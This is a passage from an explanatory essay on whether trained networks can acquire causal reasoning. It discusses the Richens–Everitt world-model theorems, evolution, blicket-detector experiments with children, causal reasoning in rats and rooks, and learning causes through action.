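If the first four claims are true, training will find causal reasoning without special machinery. Proponents cite evolution as evidence that local search can succeed at this task.

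### A computation that networks can represent

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that causal reasoning is a computation. Working out that the man forced into shorts buys ice cream with probability 0.5 took two multiplications and an addition, and a program can follow the rules of the do-calculus. But these calculations start from a list of variables, such as the weather, that somebody has already drawn up. There is no comparable procedure for proposing good hypotheses, and another participant in the inner-alignment discussion expected a capable system to do it with a jumble of learned rules of thumb. Those rules would still be a computation, but they would be very hard to write by hand, which is a reason to prefer training.

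Xia and colleagues support the second premise by proving that neural causal models can match any structural causal model. However, their models have a separate network for each variable, which a standard transformer lacks. Lang's argument for transformers relies on their ability to reuse their own output. A transformer performs a fixed number of steps in a single pass, so it will fail on a long enough chain of causes. With unlimited room to write down intermediate results and read them back, it can in principle represent any computation. Most everyday causal problems need only a few lines of notes.

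### What the tasks have to reward

In Byrnes's example, the memory of leaving the ball alone is essential because the order of events is by itself a poor guide to causes. A rooster crows before dawn, but silencing it would not delay the sunrise. The two memories of the ball are informative because the person chose whether to kick it. Lang makes a similar point about agents.

Byrnes also assumes a good deal of built-in machinery. In his account, the brain has an innate ability to combine remembered pieces into models of a situation and to search for the one that best fits everything it knows. For example, people who hear that a friend has a "banana blanket" quickly settle on a blanket with pictures of bananas on it. His view therefore counts against a special module for causation, but it doesn't imply that any large network would learn causal reasoning.

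Even with causal data, an agent may have no reason to learn about causes. If it plays one game under fixed conditions, it may earn the maximum reward through habits that happen to work. The third premise therefore requires tasks in which such habits fail. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems about what an agent must have learned if it succeeds at such tasks.

### Agents that cope with changed conditions

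Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that keeps making good decisions when its surroundings change. They describe the surroundings with a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a causal diagram and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. Such a network determines the effects of interventions but, unlike a structural causal model, does not determine counterfactuals. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and on some variables that the decision must not affect. Medical diagnosis fits this description because the diagnosis does not change which disease the patient has.

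Next, someone intervenes on the surroundings. The theorem uses local interventions, which alter a variable without regard to the values of the others, for example by fixing it, adding a constant to it or swapping yes and no. It also uses mixtures, in which a lottery with known odds picks the intervention. The agent knows which intervention or lottery applies but gets no practice under the new conditions. In slides about the paper, the Causal Incentives Working Group (2024) gives the example of a system that diagnoses a disease from symptoms. If patients start receiving a painkiller, the system has to allow for the drug's effect on their symptoms.

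An agent's regret is the average utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. Richens and Everitt first consider an agent with no regret under any local intervention or mixture of such interventions. They exclude tasks in which one policy is best whatever the conditions, since an agent could learn that policy and nothing else. They prove that, for almost all remaining tasks, the agent's decisions determine the entire causal network upstream of the utility, including which variables affect which and with what probabilities.

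The LessWrong writer Dalcy explains the intuition in *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*. To keep utility high while someone interferes with the direct causes of utility, an agent must know how those causes affect utility. Someone could also interfere with the causes of those causes, so the agent must know about them too, and so on for everything upstream.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices by finding the lotteries at which those choices change. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet on whether the man from the earlier example will buy an ice cream. The agent wins £3 if he does and loses £1 if he doesn't. If the probability of a purchase is p, accepting gains 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 pounds on average, so the agent should accept when p is above 0.25.

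A tester now announces a lottery. With probability q, someone will make the man wear shorts. Otherwise, someone will stop him from buying ice cream. The agent knows q but not the result of the draw, so

p = q × P(ice cream | do(shorts))

If the sun causes both shorts and ice cream, p is 0.5q, and a perfect agent starts accepting the bet when q passes 0.5. If shorts cause ice cream, p is 0.74q, and the agent starts accepting at about 0.34. The tester raises q in small steps, notes where the agent switches, and divides 0.25 by that value to recover P(ice cream | do(shorts)). The tester then repeats this with trousers. If the sun is the cause, the agent switches at 0.5 again, which shows that clothes make no difference. If shorts are the cause, it switches at about 0.96.

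This works even though the tester sees only the agent's bets and never the man, his clothes or the weather. But what the agent needs to know depends on the task. If it never sees the man's clothes, it can do well without knowing how the weather affects them, because in the sun model clothes don't affect ice cream. But it does need to know how the weather affects his clothes if it uses his shorts as a clue to the weather.

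The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the results but not their average. An agent that optimizes only the average could ignore that variable.

Real agents make mistakes, so a second theorem allows some regret. In the sun model, accepting the bet gains 2q − 1 pounds on average. An agent with a permitted regret of 10p could switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, so the tester's estimate of P(ice cream | do(shorts)) would fall between 0.45 and 0.56. Halving the permitted regret would roughly halve the error. Richens and Everitt prove that in general, for small regret, the error grows in proportion to the regret. The reconstructed diagram may also leave out weak causal links.

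They also prove the converse, that anyone who has the full causal network can calculate the best policy after any intervention, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables. If the network is slightly wrong, the regret is small and roughly proportional to the error. Good decisions under every local intervention therefore require the same information as an approximately correct causal model. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) develops the converse for agents that have a causal model but do not know which intervention has occurred. Such an agent assigns probabilities to both the possible interventions and the possible states of the world, and uses these probabilities to plan.

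These results also limit what training can achieve. Suppose a system learns to predict a disease from a symptom, using passive records of the two. To keep predicting well after interventions on either, it has to know whether the disease causes the symptom or the reverse. Richens and Everitt point out that the training problem therefore contains a hidden problem of causal discovery, which neither a statistician nor a robust agent can solve from passive records of two variables without further assumptions.

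### Agents that pursue distant goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked a related question about new goals in an unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. For each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states are fixed. A world model is an internal representation that can be used to predict the effects of actions, and here it is an estimate of those probabilities.

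The agent receives goals made of sub-goals to complete in order, and a goal may offer several alternative sequences. Goals have a maximum depth n, the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. A failure rate δ limits how far the agent may fall short. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of any agent that meets this standard on all goals up to depth n determine every transition probability P to within

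√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof again uses forced choices. Suppose a certain push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. A tester gives a robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a green button and then open the door at most k times in its next 100 tries, or press a red button and then open it more than k times. The robot has to make the tries either way, so its choice of button is a bet on the number of successes. For values of k up to 69, more than k successes is more likely, and a perfect robot presses red. From 70 upwards it presses green. The tester can therefore estimate the probability at about 0.7 from where the robot switches, without seeing the door.

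An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong value of k, but only near 70, where the alternatives are almost equally likely and a wrong choice barely lowers its chance of success. With a failure rate of 0.1, the formula limits the error to 0.068 for goals of depth 101 and 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. Even if the robot were only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best possible policy, the limit at the greater depth would be 0.02. Long goals are so demanding that any consistent success at them requires fairly accurate knowledge.

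Rare events are an exception. If something happens once in a thousand attempts, the error limit at depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.0047, nearly five times the event's probability. An agent could therefore meet the standard without knowing that the event was possible. This matters outside the theorem's setting, where rare events may be disasters. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out permanent damage.

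Another exception covers agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect only at immediate goals, its choices need not provide any information about the size of any transition probability. If the robot only has to open the door on its next move, it needs to know that pushing works better than pulling. It makes the same choice whether pushing and pulling succeed 90% and 10% of the time or 41% and 40%.

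They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. None of the agents met the theorem's standard, because each failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a town's state each day consists of the weather and the man's clothes. To pursue new goals, an agent needs to predict tomorrow's weather and clothes from today's and from its own action. It does not need to know whether the sun causes the shorts or the shorts cause the sun, because either model can produce the same transition probabilities. If somebody started hiding the man's trousers, however, the agent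 would need to know which causes which.

### Extensions of the theorems

Richens and Everitt's theorem did not cover decisions that change the agent's surroundings, so it excluded most of reinforcement learning. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it to sequences of such decisions in 2025, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026).

The theorem about distant goals assumed an agent that never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do. Suppose one alternative succeeds with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent may fall 10% short of the best policy. It has to choose the better alternative at least 89% of the time, so a tester can still tell which one it favours. The proof needs a failure rate below one half. The paper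 also extends the result to agents that cannot see the full state, and reduces the range of goals that an agent has to master.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to do well only on average over a set of test goals. This is more realistic but gives a weaker guarantee. One part of the paper's error bound shrinks as goals get longer, but another is proportional to the agent's average regret and does not shrink, so increasing goal length no longer makes up for frequent failure.

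Nayebi also shows that these goals do not force an agent to encode counterfactuals. Even perfect knowledge of what each action leads to does not generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. For example, the drug that saves a tenth of patients and kills another tenth has the same trial results as a drug with no effect. The theorems therefore support the third premise for interventions but not for counterfactuals, the top level of the hierarchy.

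In the original theorems, the agent knows which goal or environment it faces. Yamin and colleagues consider an agent that has to work out its environment from experience. For example, a maze might have a fork where the exit is to the left in one version and to the right in the other. The agent always reaches the fork and loses 10 points for a wrong turn. If its average score is within one point of the best possible in both versions, it takes the wrong turn at most a tenth of the time in each. Since the fork looks the same in both, the agent has to use its memory to tell them apart. Its memory states in the two versions must differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

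Yamin and colleagues also prove that a tester could reconstruct the effects of individual actions from an agent's memory. But they assume that the memory already contains enough to predict how well each action would serve a range of goals about the next state. That is close to assuming the conclusion, so the result about the fork is more informative.

### What the theorems leave open

All these results assume an agent that is already competent and show what it must have learned. They therefore also show that a system without the relevant causal knowledge will fail under some change of conditions, which Pearl could cite in support of his view as easily as Lang could. Richens and Everitt write that agents trained across many environments have an incentive to learn a causal model, but that this does not imply a simple reward signal is enough to produce one. The theorems also set no limit on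 how much training is needed.

The theorem about changed conditions also requires low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every variable, which no training programme covers. A network could do well under the changes it was trained on and still rely on a pattern that fails under a new one. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, which seems reasonable, but the theorem does not specify which part.

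The theorems also do not prove that an agent uses the model its choices encode. In the betting example, a lookup table could contain the entry "accept if q is above 0.5" for shorts and a similar entry for every other lottery. Its bets would be perfect, and the tester could reconstruct the whole causal network from them. But the table does no causal reasoning when it answers, and the tester is the one who divides 0.25 by 0.5. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves a world model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent plans with it.

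A table would soon become impractical, because even 20 yes-or-no variables allow billions of interventions. A network with limited memory is therefore more likely to contain something like the causal model. This argument depends on inductive bias and memory, and does not follow from the theorems.

The term "world model" is loose enough to cause confusion. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model.

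The good regulator theorem, an older result, has a similar problem. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that anything able to control a system well has to be a model of it, but their theorem allows the "model" to be a rule that takes the same action in every state. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer can always interpret an agent that regulates something successfully as having a model, but that model may be trivial. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without representing how heat spreads. The DeepMind theorems avoid that triviality because they show that the environment's true probabilities can be recovered from an agent's choices. Researchers still have to look inside a network to find out whether it reasons with that information.

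### Whether local search gets there

The fourth premise is false as a general rule. Local search can stall, and it may find a shortcut that earns the same reward as causal reasoning. But the premise only has to hold for causal reasoning, and only when the tasks are varied enough that shortcuts earn less reward.

One objection in the inner-alignment discussion was that local search stops at whichever adequate model is easiest to reach. Such a search could hardly think of many rival explanations and design experiments to choose between them, as human scientists do, or even consider what else a speaker might have meant by an ambiguous remark.

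The defender of local search agreed that gradient descent is not powerful enough to do science directly, but thought it was powerful enough to find an agent that does. The objector then described how this might work. Local training could produce a network whose thinking is not local, because the network could consider several very different models of the world in a single pass, judge how plausible each one is, and then act.

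This answers the objection well, because a search need not resemble what it finds. But the search does need a path to such a network along which each small change improves performance. Half a procedure for comparing hypotheses may be useless, or it may already help a little on easy problems. That depends on the tasks, including whether some of them are easy. Meta-learning may provide such a path, since it rewards a network for learning to work out each new situation faster.

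Another reason Lang gave for optimism was the AI researcher Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human ways of thinking. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes one such attempt from the 1970s. Researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The rules left out any expertise that the doctors could not put into words.

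The lesson is drawn from past contests and does not guarantee the result of the next one. It also applies better to a hand-drawn diagram of the causes of a disease, which has much in common with the doctors' rules, than to Bengio's preference for sparse, reusable mechanisms. That preference contains no medical knowledge and could benefit from more computation as much as a plain transformer does.

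Lang was also suspicious of the other side's motives. He had designed architectures himself, and observed that people in that field have a strong incentive to claim that intelligence needs a special ingredient, because they produce such ingredients. That is a reason to read their claims carefully, but companies that sell large models have an equally strong incentive to claim that scale is enough. We therefore can't learn much about causal reasoning from either side's motives.

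### Evolution as an existence proof

Evolution shows that a blind process of variation and selection can produce causal reasoning. Humans reason about causes, and no designer who understood causation built them.

But evolution searched over much more than the weights of a fixed network. Genes influence the brain's layout and learning rules, and experience then adjusts the connections within each lifetime. The closest equivalent in AI is an automated search over architectures. Someone who believes that transformers will never reason causally can therefore accept the example and conclude only that a search would have to find a different design.

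Evolution can also change the structure it works on, while gradient descent adjusts numbers in a fixed structure. For example, a mutation can duplicate a gene, and the copy can then take on a new function. Gradient descent could therefore be far faster than evolution where a smooth path exists, and still fail to reach something that evolution reached by changing the structure.

Animals also acted on the world throughout, and lived or died by the results, so their history supports Lang's expectation about agents better than it supports any claim about systems that only read. But evolution did not have to discover everything we now call causal reasoning. People invented the controlled trial and taught it to one another long after the human brain had evolved, and a language model can read about controlled trials from the start.

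It is also hard to tell from one success how likely success was. Only creatures that can reason about causes can ask how they came to do so, and they will find a successful search in their own past however rarely such searches succeed. Many other animal lineages have evolved for as long as ours without learning to run experiments.

The claim that only efficiency is in doubt is therefore well supported for a search that can change its architecture and act in a rich environment. Gradient descent on a fixed architecture may also have no path to causal reasoning, and evolution's success can't show whether it does, because evolution took a different route.

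## The view that causal reasoning is not one capability

A third view is that causal reasoning consists of several abilities, and that a person, an animal or a program can have some of them without the others. Pearl and his opponents usually treat it as a single thing that a system either has or lacks. Memory turned out to consist of several abilities. Some people with amnesia get better at a new skill from day to day while insisting that they have never practised it, so it makes little sense to ask whether they have lost their memory. If causal reasoning is similar, then asking whether it needs special machinery is a badly formed question, because some of the abilities might need it and others might not.

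Most of the evidence comes from experiments on people and other animals. People are the only kind of system that everyone in the dispute agrees can reason causally.

### Illness and broken phones

Someone who reads that Hugh sat near sneezing passengers on the subway and now has COVID will assume he caught it from them. In *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness*, Hauptman and Bedny used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, to see which brain regions people use to make such inferences.

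One hypothesis was that a general system handles causal inference on every subject. Researchers had suggested that this system might be the brain's language network, its logical reasoning network, or a dedicated "causal engine" in the prefrontal cortex. The rival hypothesis was that the brain stores causal knowledge about a subject with its other knowledge of that subject. Inferences about illness would then depend on regions that represent living things. Before collecting data, Hauptman and Bedny predicted that these inferences would involve the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain that responds more to people and animals than to objects.

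Twenty adults read 152 two-sentence stories in the scanner. In a quarter of the stories, someone did something that could make them ill and then fell ill. In another quarter, an accident damaged an object. For example, Jake dropped his things on the subway and now has a shattered phone. The other half mismatched the same sentences, so that Lynn dropped her things on the subway and now has COVID. The readers pressed a button to report whether anything magical had happened, as it did in a few extra stories, so they did not have to judge causes.

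The precuneus responded more to the illness stories than to the stories about broken objects or the mismatched ones, mainly in the left hemisphere. The stories about broken objects instead activated a region that people use when thinking about places. When the same adults read about other people's mistaken beliefs, a different part of the precuneus responded, next to the one that responded to illness. No cortical region responded more to causal stories than to mismatched ones for both illness and broken objects, and the language network responded more to the mismatched stories.

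This is good evidence that people store causal knowledge by subject, but weaker evidence against a general system for causal reasoning. The readers already knew that sneezing spreads disease, so they had little to work out. Parts of the prefrontal cortex were more active during one type of mismatched story, and Hauptman and Bedny acknowledge that the readers may have been searching for a connection. If so, a general system would have been most active during the stories that the comparison treated as non-causal. Hauptman and Bedny leave open the possibility that people use general mechanisms to discover unfamiliar causes, or to work backwards from symptoms to a disease as doctors do.

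Separate locations also do not prove separate methods, because two brain regions could run the same procedure on different information. The study divides causal reasoning by subject, whereas Pearl's hierarchy divides it by type of question. None of the stories required a reader to distinguish an observation from an intervention.

### Children and the blicket detector

Psychologists built a machine called a blicket detector to study how people learn about unfamiliar causes. The machine lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks on it, and the experimenter tells a child that these blocks are "blickets". A block's appearance doesn't show whether it is a blicket. The child watches a few demonstrations and then says which blocks are blickets.

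In one task, block A sets off the machine, block B does not, and then the two together set it off twice. In another, A alone sets it off three times, and B alone sets it off twice and fails once. In both tasks, the machine plays music on two of the three occasions when B is on it, but four-year-olds called B a blicket only 16% of the time in the first task, compared with 78% in the second. They allowed for the fact that A could explain the music in the first task, rather than just counting how often B went with it.

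Backward blocking is a harder task. A and B set off the machine together, and then A does so alone. A is certainly a blicket, but B may or may not be, so a child should judge B by how common blickets are. In one version, the children first saw 12 other blocks, two of which were blickets. Counting A, that makes 3 blickets among 13 blocks, which suggests a probability of 3/13, or 0.23, for B. Four-year-olds called B a blicket 25% of the time. When 10 of the first 12 blocks were blickets, the same reasoning gives 11/13, or 0.85, and the children called B a blicket 81% of the time.

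Seeing A set off the machine alone changes what children think of B, even though B is not on the machine at the time. When blickets were rare, children called B a blicket 78% of the time if they had seen the two blocks only together. A simple associative learner would not make this adjustment, because it updates only what it has learned about the objects present.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues explained such results by proposing that children build causal maps, internal diagrams of what causes what, and test them against evidence much as scientists do. According to *Using domain-general principles to explain children's causal reasoning abilities* (McClelland and Thompson, 2007), Gopnik's group attributed this to a mental module that specialises in causal inference, works the same way on every subject and may depend on an inborn predisposition. The proposal resembles the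 inborn template that Pearl described to Bengio.

McClelland and Thompson doubted that anyone could say when a causal module should take over. Suppose a bar on a pivot joins two objects, so that moving one moves the other. A child who can see the bar needs only a basic grasp of physics to predict this. If a screen hides the bar, she is supposed to need the causal module to make the same prediction. But if the objects move together closely enough, she may guess that there is a bar, and then it is unclear which kind of reasoning she is using.

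They also built a small neural network to show that the module was unnecessary. Its single output represented how strongly it predicted that the machine would play. They first used gradient descent to train the network on invented objects, alone and in pairs, only some of which set off the machine. It learned that one effective object is enough to make the machine play. McClelland and Thompson then froze the weights and gave the network the same demonstrations as the children. It could now change only its internal descriptions of the new blocks, which it adjusted until together they accounted for all the demonstrations.

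For instance, suppose A and B set off the machine together, and A then fails to set it off alone. The second demonstration pushes A's description towards "ineffective". B's description then has to move towards "effective", since otherwise nothing would explain the music in the first demonstration.

| Demonstrations | How often four-year-olds called B a blicket | Network's output for B |
|---|---|---|
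| A works, B fails, both together work twice | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| A works three times, B alone works twice and fails once | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Both together work twice, then A works alone (blickets rare) | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Both together work twice, then A works alone (blickets common) | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The network matched the children closely without a module for causation, but only when McClelland and Thompson had it go over all the demonstrations repeatedly. It failed when it learned from each demonstration once, in order. B was absent when A appeared alone, so B's description did not change. McClelland and Thompson conceded that replaying the demonstrations mentally at such speed might demand a lot of a child. A supporter of Gopnik could reply that revising an account until it fits all the evidence is what she meant by testing hypotheses.

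Three-year-olds called B a blicket 66% of the time in the first task, four times as often as four-year-olds. McClelland and Thompson took this as a hint that children acquire the ability through general learning. But the difference could equally mean that an inborn ability matures late, or that younger children forget some of the demonstrations.

These tasks also leave out confounding, the problem that concerns Pearl most. The experimenter decides which blocks go on the machine, so the probability of music when a block is on the machine is the same as the probability of music if someone puts it there. The children and the network were interpreting experiments, which is an important part of causal reasoning, but they did not have to notice that a correlation might mislead them. Researchers have since trained networks with billions of times as many weights, and now give blicket-style tasks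 to AI agents.

### Rats that ring their own doorbell

Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal reasoning in rats*, tested whether animals distinguish what they observe from what they cause. The rats learned that a tone followed a light and, in separate sessions, that food followed the same light. The light corresponds to the sun in the earlier example, the tone to the shorts, and the food to the ice cream. A rat that hears the tone has some reason to expect food, because the tone is evidence of the light.

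A lever then appeared in the cage, and pressing it sounded the tone. A rat that has produced the tone itself should no longer treat it as evidence of the light or of food, just as someone who rings their own doorbell does not expect a visitor. The rats put their noses into the food trough less often after a tone they had produced than after one they had only heard. When a noise had come directly before food in training, so that the rats could take it to be a cause of the food, producing the noise themselves made no significant difference to how often they did this.

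Leising, Wong and colleagues point out in *The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats* that a simple associative account predicts no difference for the tone either, because the link between tone and food is the same whoever sounds the tone. But Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009) offered a simpler explanation in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*: a rat busy with the lever is less likely to be at the trough. The result with the noise counts against this, since pressing the lever should have kept the rats from the trough then too. However, a rat may be harder to distract from a signal that has come directly before food. Other researchers suggested that the rats had learned to associate pressing the lever with no food.

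Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, repeated the experiment with 20 rats. Ten of the rats could sound the tone, and each had a partner in another cage that heard it at the same time. The original experimenters had counted visits to the trough over ten-second periods, whereas Bowers and Timberlake recorded the rats continuously, including their behaviour before the tone began, at the lever, and elsewhere in the cage.

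Bowers and Timberlake found the same main effect, but concluded that the details fitted neither a causal map in the rat's head nor competition between the lever and the trough. They proposed that rats seize levers when their drive to feed is at a peak, much as they would seize a cricket. On this account, a rat that has just seized a lever is in a different state from one that hears the tone at some other moment, so it behaves differently. Bowers and Timberlake accept that the rats did what a causal model predicts, but they disagree about why.

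Dwyer later wrote *Uncertainty & associations in rats* with Michael Waldmann, one of the original experimenters. They note that the wider importance of such studies depends on whether simpler processes could produce the same behaviour. The rats therefore meet the behavioural standard for one piece of causal reasoning in one situation, but the internal process remains in doubt.

### When association is powerful enough

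Psychologists who study animals usually accept that a species can reason causally only after ruling out associative learning. Halina (2022) argues in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* that the standard tests cannot rule it out. One of her examples is an experiment in which rooks had to get food out of a transparent tube with a working trap and a dummy trap. Seven of the eight rooks learned to solve one tube and then solved another with a different dummy trap. They were then given two more tubes that had no useful visual cue in common. Only one bird, Guillem, solved both, and the experimenters tentatively suggested that he might have understood how the traps worked.

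Halina explains Guillem's success with unlimited associative learning, an ability that the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka attribute to almost all vertebrates. An animal with this ability can associate a practically limitless range of things and actions, including new combinations and events separated in time. In their account, it constantly predicts what it will sense next and revises its internal model when it is wrong. A young rook that handles many objects will find that solid things never pass through each other, that unsupported things fall, and that the colour of a barrier predicts very little. It could then avoid an unfamiliar trap, whatever it looked like.

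Halina recommends that psychologists stop treating associative learning as the default explanation, consider a wider range of hypotheses, and study animals' errors, biases and limits as well as their successes, rather than respond with ever harder tests. Two animals that solve a problem in different ways may both succeed on an easy version but fail differently on a harder one.

If associative learning can build a model of the physical world and apply it to an unfamiliar tube, it is hard to say what causal reasoning would add. Part of the confusion is that psychologists and Pearl use "association" differently. Psychologists include learning the results of one's own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. Pearl puts the results of actions on the second level of his hierarchy, above association. So an associative explanation of a rook's success doesn't show that a system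 limited to the first level could also succeed, because the rook grew up intervening on objects.

### Where new hypotheses come from

A child with two blocks has only four possibilities to consider, since each block either is or isn't a blicket. Outside the laboratory, people have to think of the possibilities themselves. *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models* (Bramley, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) argues that they do this by local search, making small, partly random changes to a theory that play the role of mutations in evolution.

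The main example involves magic eggs that change the length of any stick they touch. The new length is the old length times the number of stripes on the egg, minus the number of spots. An egg with three stripes and one spot turns a stick of length 2 into one of length 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. A program that assembled rules at random from a small stock of parts would produce this one about once in 31,000 attempts. But someone who already believes that the spots are added only needs to change a plus to a minus.

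People can also store a useful fragment and build on it later. In an experiment by Zhao, Lucas and Bramley, everyone saw the same six examples, three of them with spotless eggs, but the order varied. None of the people who began with the eggs that had both stripes and spots found the rule, even after seeing the spotless eggs. Several settled on complicated theories with special exceptions. Almost half of those who began with the spotless eggs found the rule, presumably because they first worked out what stripes do and then had only the spots to explain. This group's accuracy in predicting new cases was 45%, against 22% for the other group.

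This separates thinking of the correct rule from recognising it. Anybody who failed could have checked the rule against the six examples in a minute or two if someone had suggested it. Adults are evidently far from perfect at the part of causal reasoning that involves thinking of a rule, which matters when researchers compare them with language models.

Defenders of local search can use the theory as a second example besides evolution, since it suggests that people also reach their causal theories by small steps and sometimes get stuck. But the search Bramley and colleagues describe changes explicit rules, not the weights of a network, and it starts with ready-made parts such as multiplication. They point out that two very simple operations are enough in principle to build any program. But starting with only those would make the search far longer, and they acknowledge that even practical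 versions need a lot of computation. So the model shows how a mind might find a causal theory once it has a language for stating one, but doesn't explain how the mind got that language.

### What a causal learner can do without

Blaisdell and colleagues evaluated their rats against the predictions of a formal causal model, and Gopnik's group did the same with children. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) argue that structural causal models make several assumptions that human reasoning does not need.

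One assumption is that somebody has already chosen and measured the variables. People have to pick out objects and events from what they see and hear, and their choice often depends on their purpose. Someone planning a journey sees a bicycle as a way of getting to work, but when its chain breaks, they see it as a collection of gears and links.

Another common assumption is that the arrows in a causal diagram never form a loop. In a ring of dominoes, each could knock over either neighbour. Anyone can predict what a push will do, but the direction of cause and effect around the ring depends on which domino they push and which way. Mathematicians have extended structural causal models to allow loops, though most work on these models still assumes there are none.

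Methods for learning causal models also often assume that mechanisms are unrelated, but people use what they know about one to predict another. Someone who knows what cups do can guess what a bowl will do, and someone who has never seen a balloon land on a porcupine knows roughly what to expect. Lange and Kording describe this as building a new causal model on the spot from general knowledge about types of things. They also doubt that learners should always aim for the one true model, since a simpler and slightly wrong one may be more useful.

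People who hold this view still require a causal model to distinguish acting from observing. They count any framework that does this as causal, whether or not it contains a diagram. They also agree with Pearl that scale alone does not stop confounders from misleading a learner. People deal with confounders by experimenting, noticing what happens first, assuming that most events have few causes, and asking someone who knows.

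The evidence that causal reasoning has several parts is much stronger than the evidence that those parts have nothing important in common. Storing knowledge about illness, interpreting a demonstration and inventing a hypothesis are different tasks, and people can do well at one and badly at another. But all three could draw on a shared ability to represent what an action would change. None of the experiments described here rules out such an ability, and the brain-imaging study did not test for it directly.

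### What the other two views can take from this

Pearl's side can point out that none of these learners started from nothing. The children had brains shaped by evolution, the blicket network had earlier training and a procedure for replaying evidence, and the search for rules about eggs started with arithmetic. Even Lange and Kording, who reject much of the formal apparatus, want engineers to build human-like inductive biases into their systems. It is harder for Pearl's side to argue from this evidence that a single engine handles every causal question, because the only study here that looked for such an engine in the brain did not find one.

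Those who think training can find causal reasoning can cite the blicket network, which learned by gradient descent and did roughly as well as four-year-olds. They can also answer the objection that local search would struggle because half of a causal reasoner may be no use at all. If the abilities are separable, each can be useful before the others exist. A rook benefits from knowing that unsupported things fall even if it never runs an experiment, and a rat benefits from discounting noises it made itself even if it has no theory of where noises come from. A search could acquire such abilities one at a time and improve with each one.

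If causal reasoning is several capabilities, search and training can find some of them without the others. Training that rewards a system for knowing what makes people ill won't necessarily make it good at working out how an unfamiliar machine works, and a high score on questions about illness would be poor evidence that it can.

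## Learning causes by acting

The rats, rooks and children in those experiments learned from actions, either their own or an experimenter's. Reinforcement learning lets a program learn from actions too. Suppose a program now chooses the clothes of the man who likes ice cream by tossing a coin each morning. Over 1,000 days he wears shorts on about 250 sunny days and 250 dull ones, and buys ice cream on 200 of those sunny days and 50 of the dull ones. The program's record therefore gives P(ice cream | shorts) = 250/500 = 0.5, which is also the value of P(ice cream | do(shorts)). The man's diary gave 0.74 because the weather influenced his choice of clothes, whereas it doesn't influence the coin.

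Agents usually act on what they observe rather than at random. Suppose the program looks out of the window and picks shorts on 90% of sunny days and 10% of dull ones, as the man used to. Its record shows 0.74 again. But the record now includes the weather, so the program can compare sunny days with other sunny days and dull days with other dull days, and it will find that clothes make no difference on either. In general, if an agent's choices depend only on chance and on things it has recorded, then

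P(outcome | observations, action) = P(outcome | observations, do(action))

The agent also has to try each action in each kind of situation. If it never chose shorts on a dull day, it would have no data on what happens when he wears them in bad weather.

### When acting is not enough

Developers sometimes train an agent on logs of other people's decisions because letting it experiment would be slow or dangerous. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) gives the example of doctors who reserve an intensive treatment for high-risk patients. An agent trained on logs that leave out the patients' risk may learn to withhold a treatment that helps. The training algorithm may be the same one that works in a game, where the agent chooses its own actions, but the doctors chose the actions in these logs. Systems that copy human behaviour have a similar problem.

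Even an agent's own behaviour can mislead it if something hidden influences both its choices and their results. Suppose a delivery robot's battery is low on half of all trips. A built-in reflex picks the short route on 90% of trips with a low battery and 10% with a full one, but the part of the robot that learns has no access to the battery reading. On either route, the robot arrives on time on 40% of trips with a low battery and 80% with a full one. Its record will therefore show that it was on time on 44% of trips by the short route and 76% by the long one, although the route makes no difference. Overriding the reflex and choosing routes at random for a few weeks would correct the mistake.

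Some environments are too narrow for an agent to tell rival causal models apart. If pulling a lever rings a bell and opens a door, an agent that can only pull the lever will never find out whether the bell plays any part in opening the door. It would have to ring the bell some other way or muffle it, and it has no reason to try if all its rewards come from opening the door.

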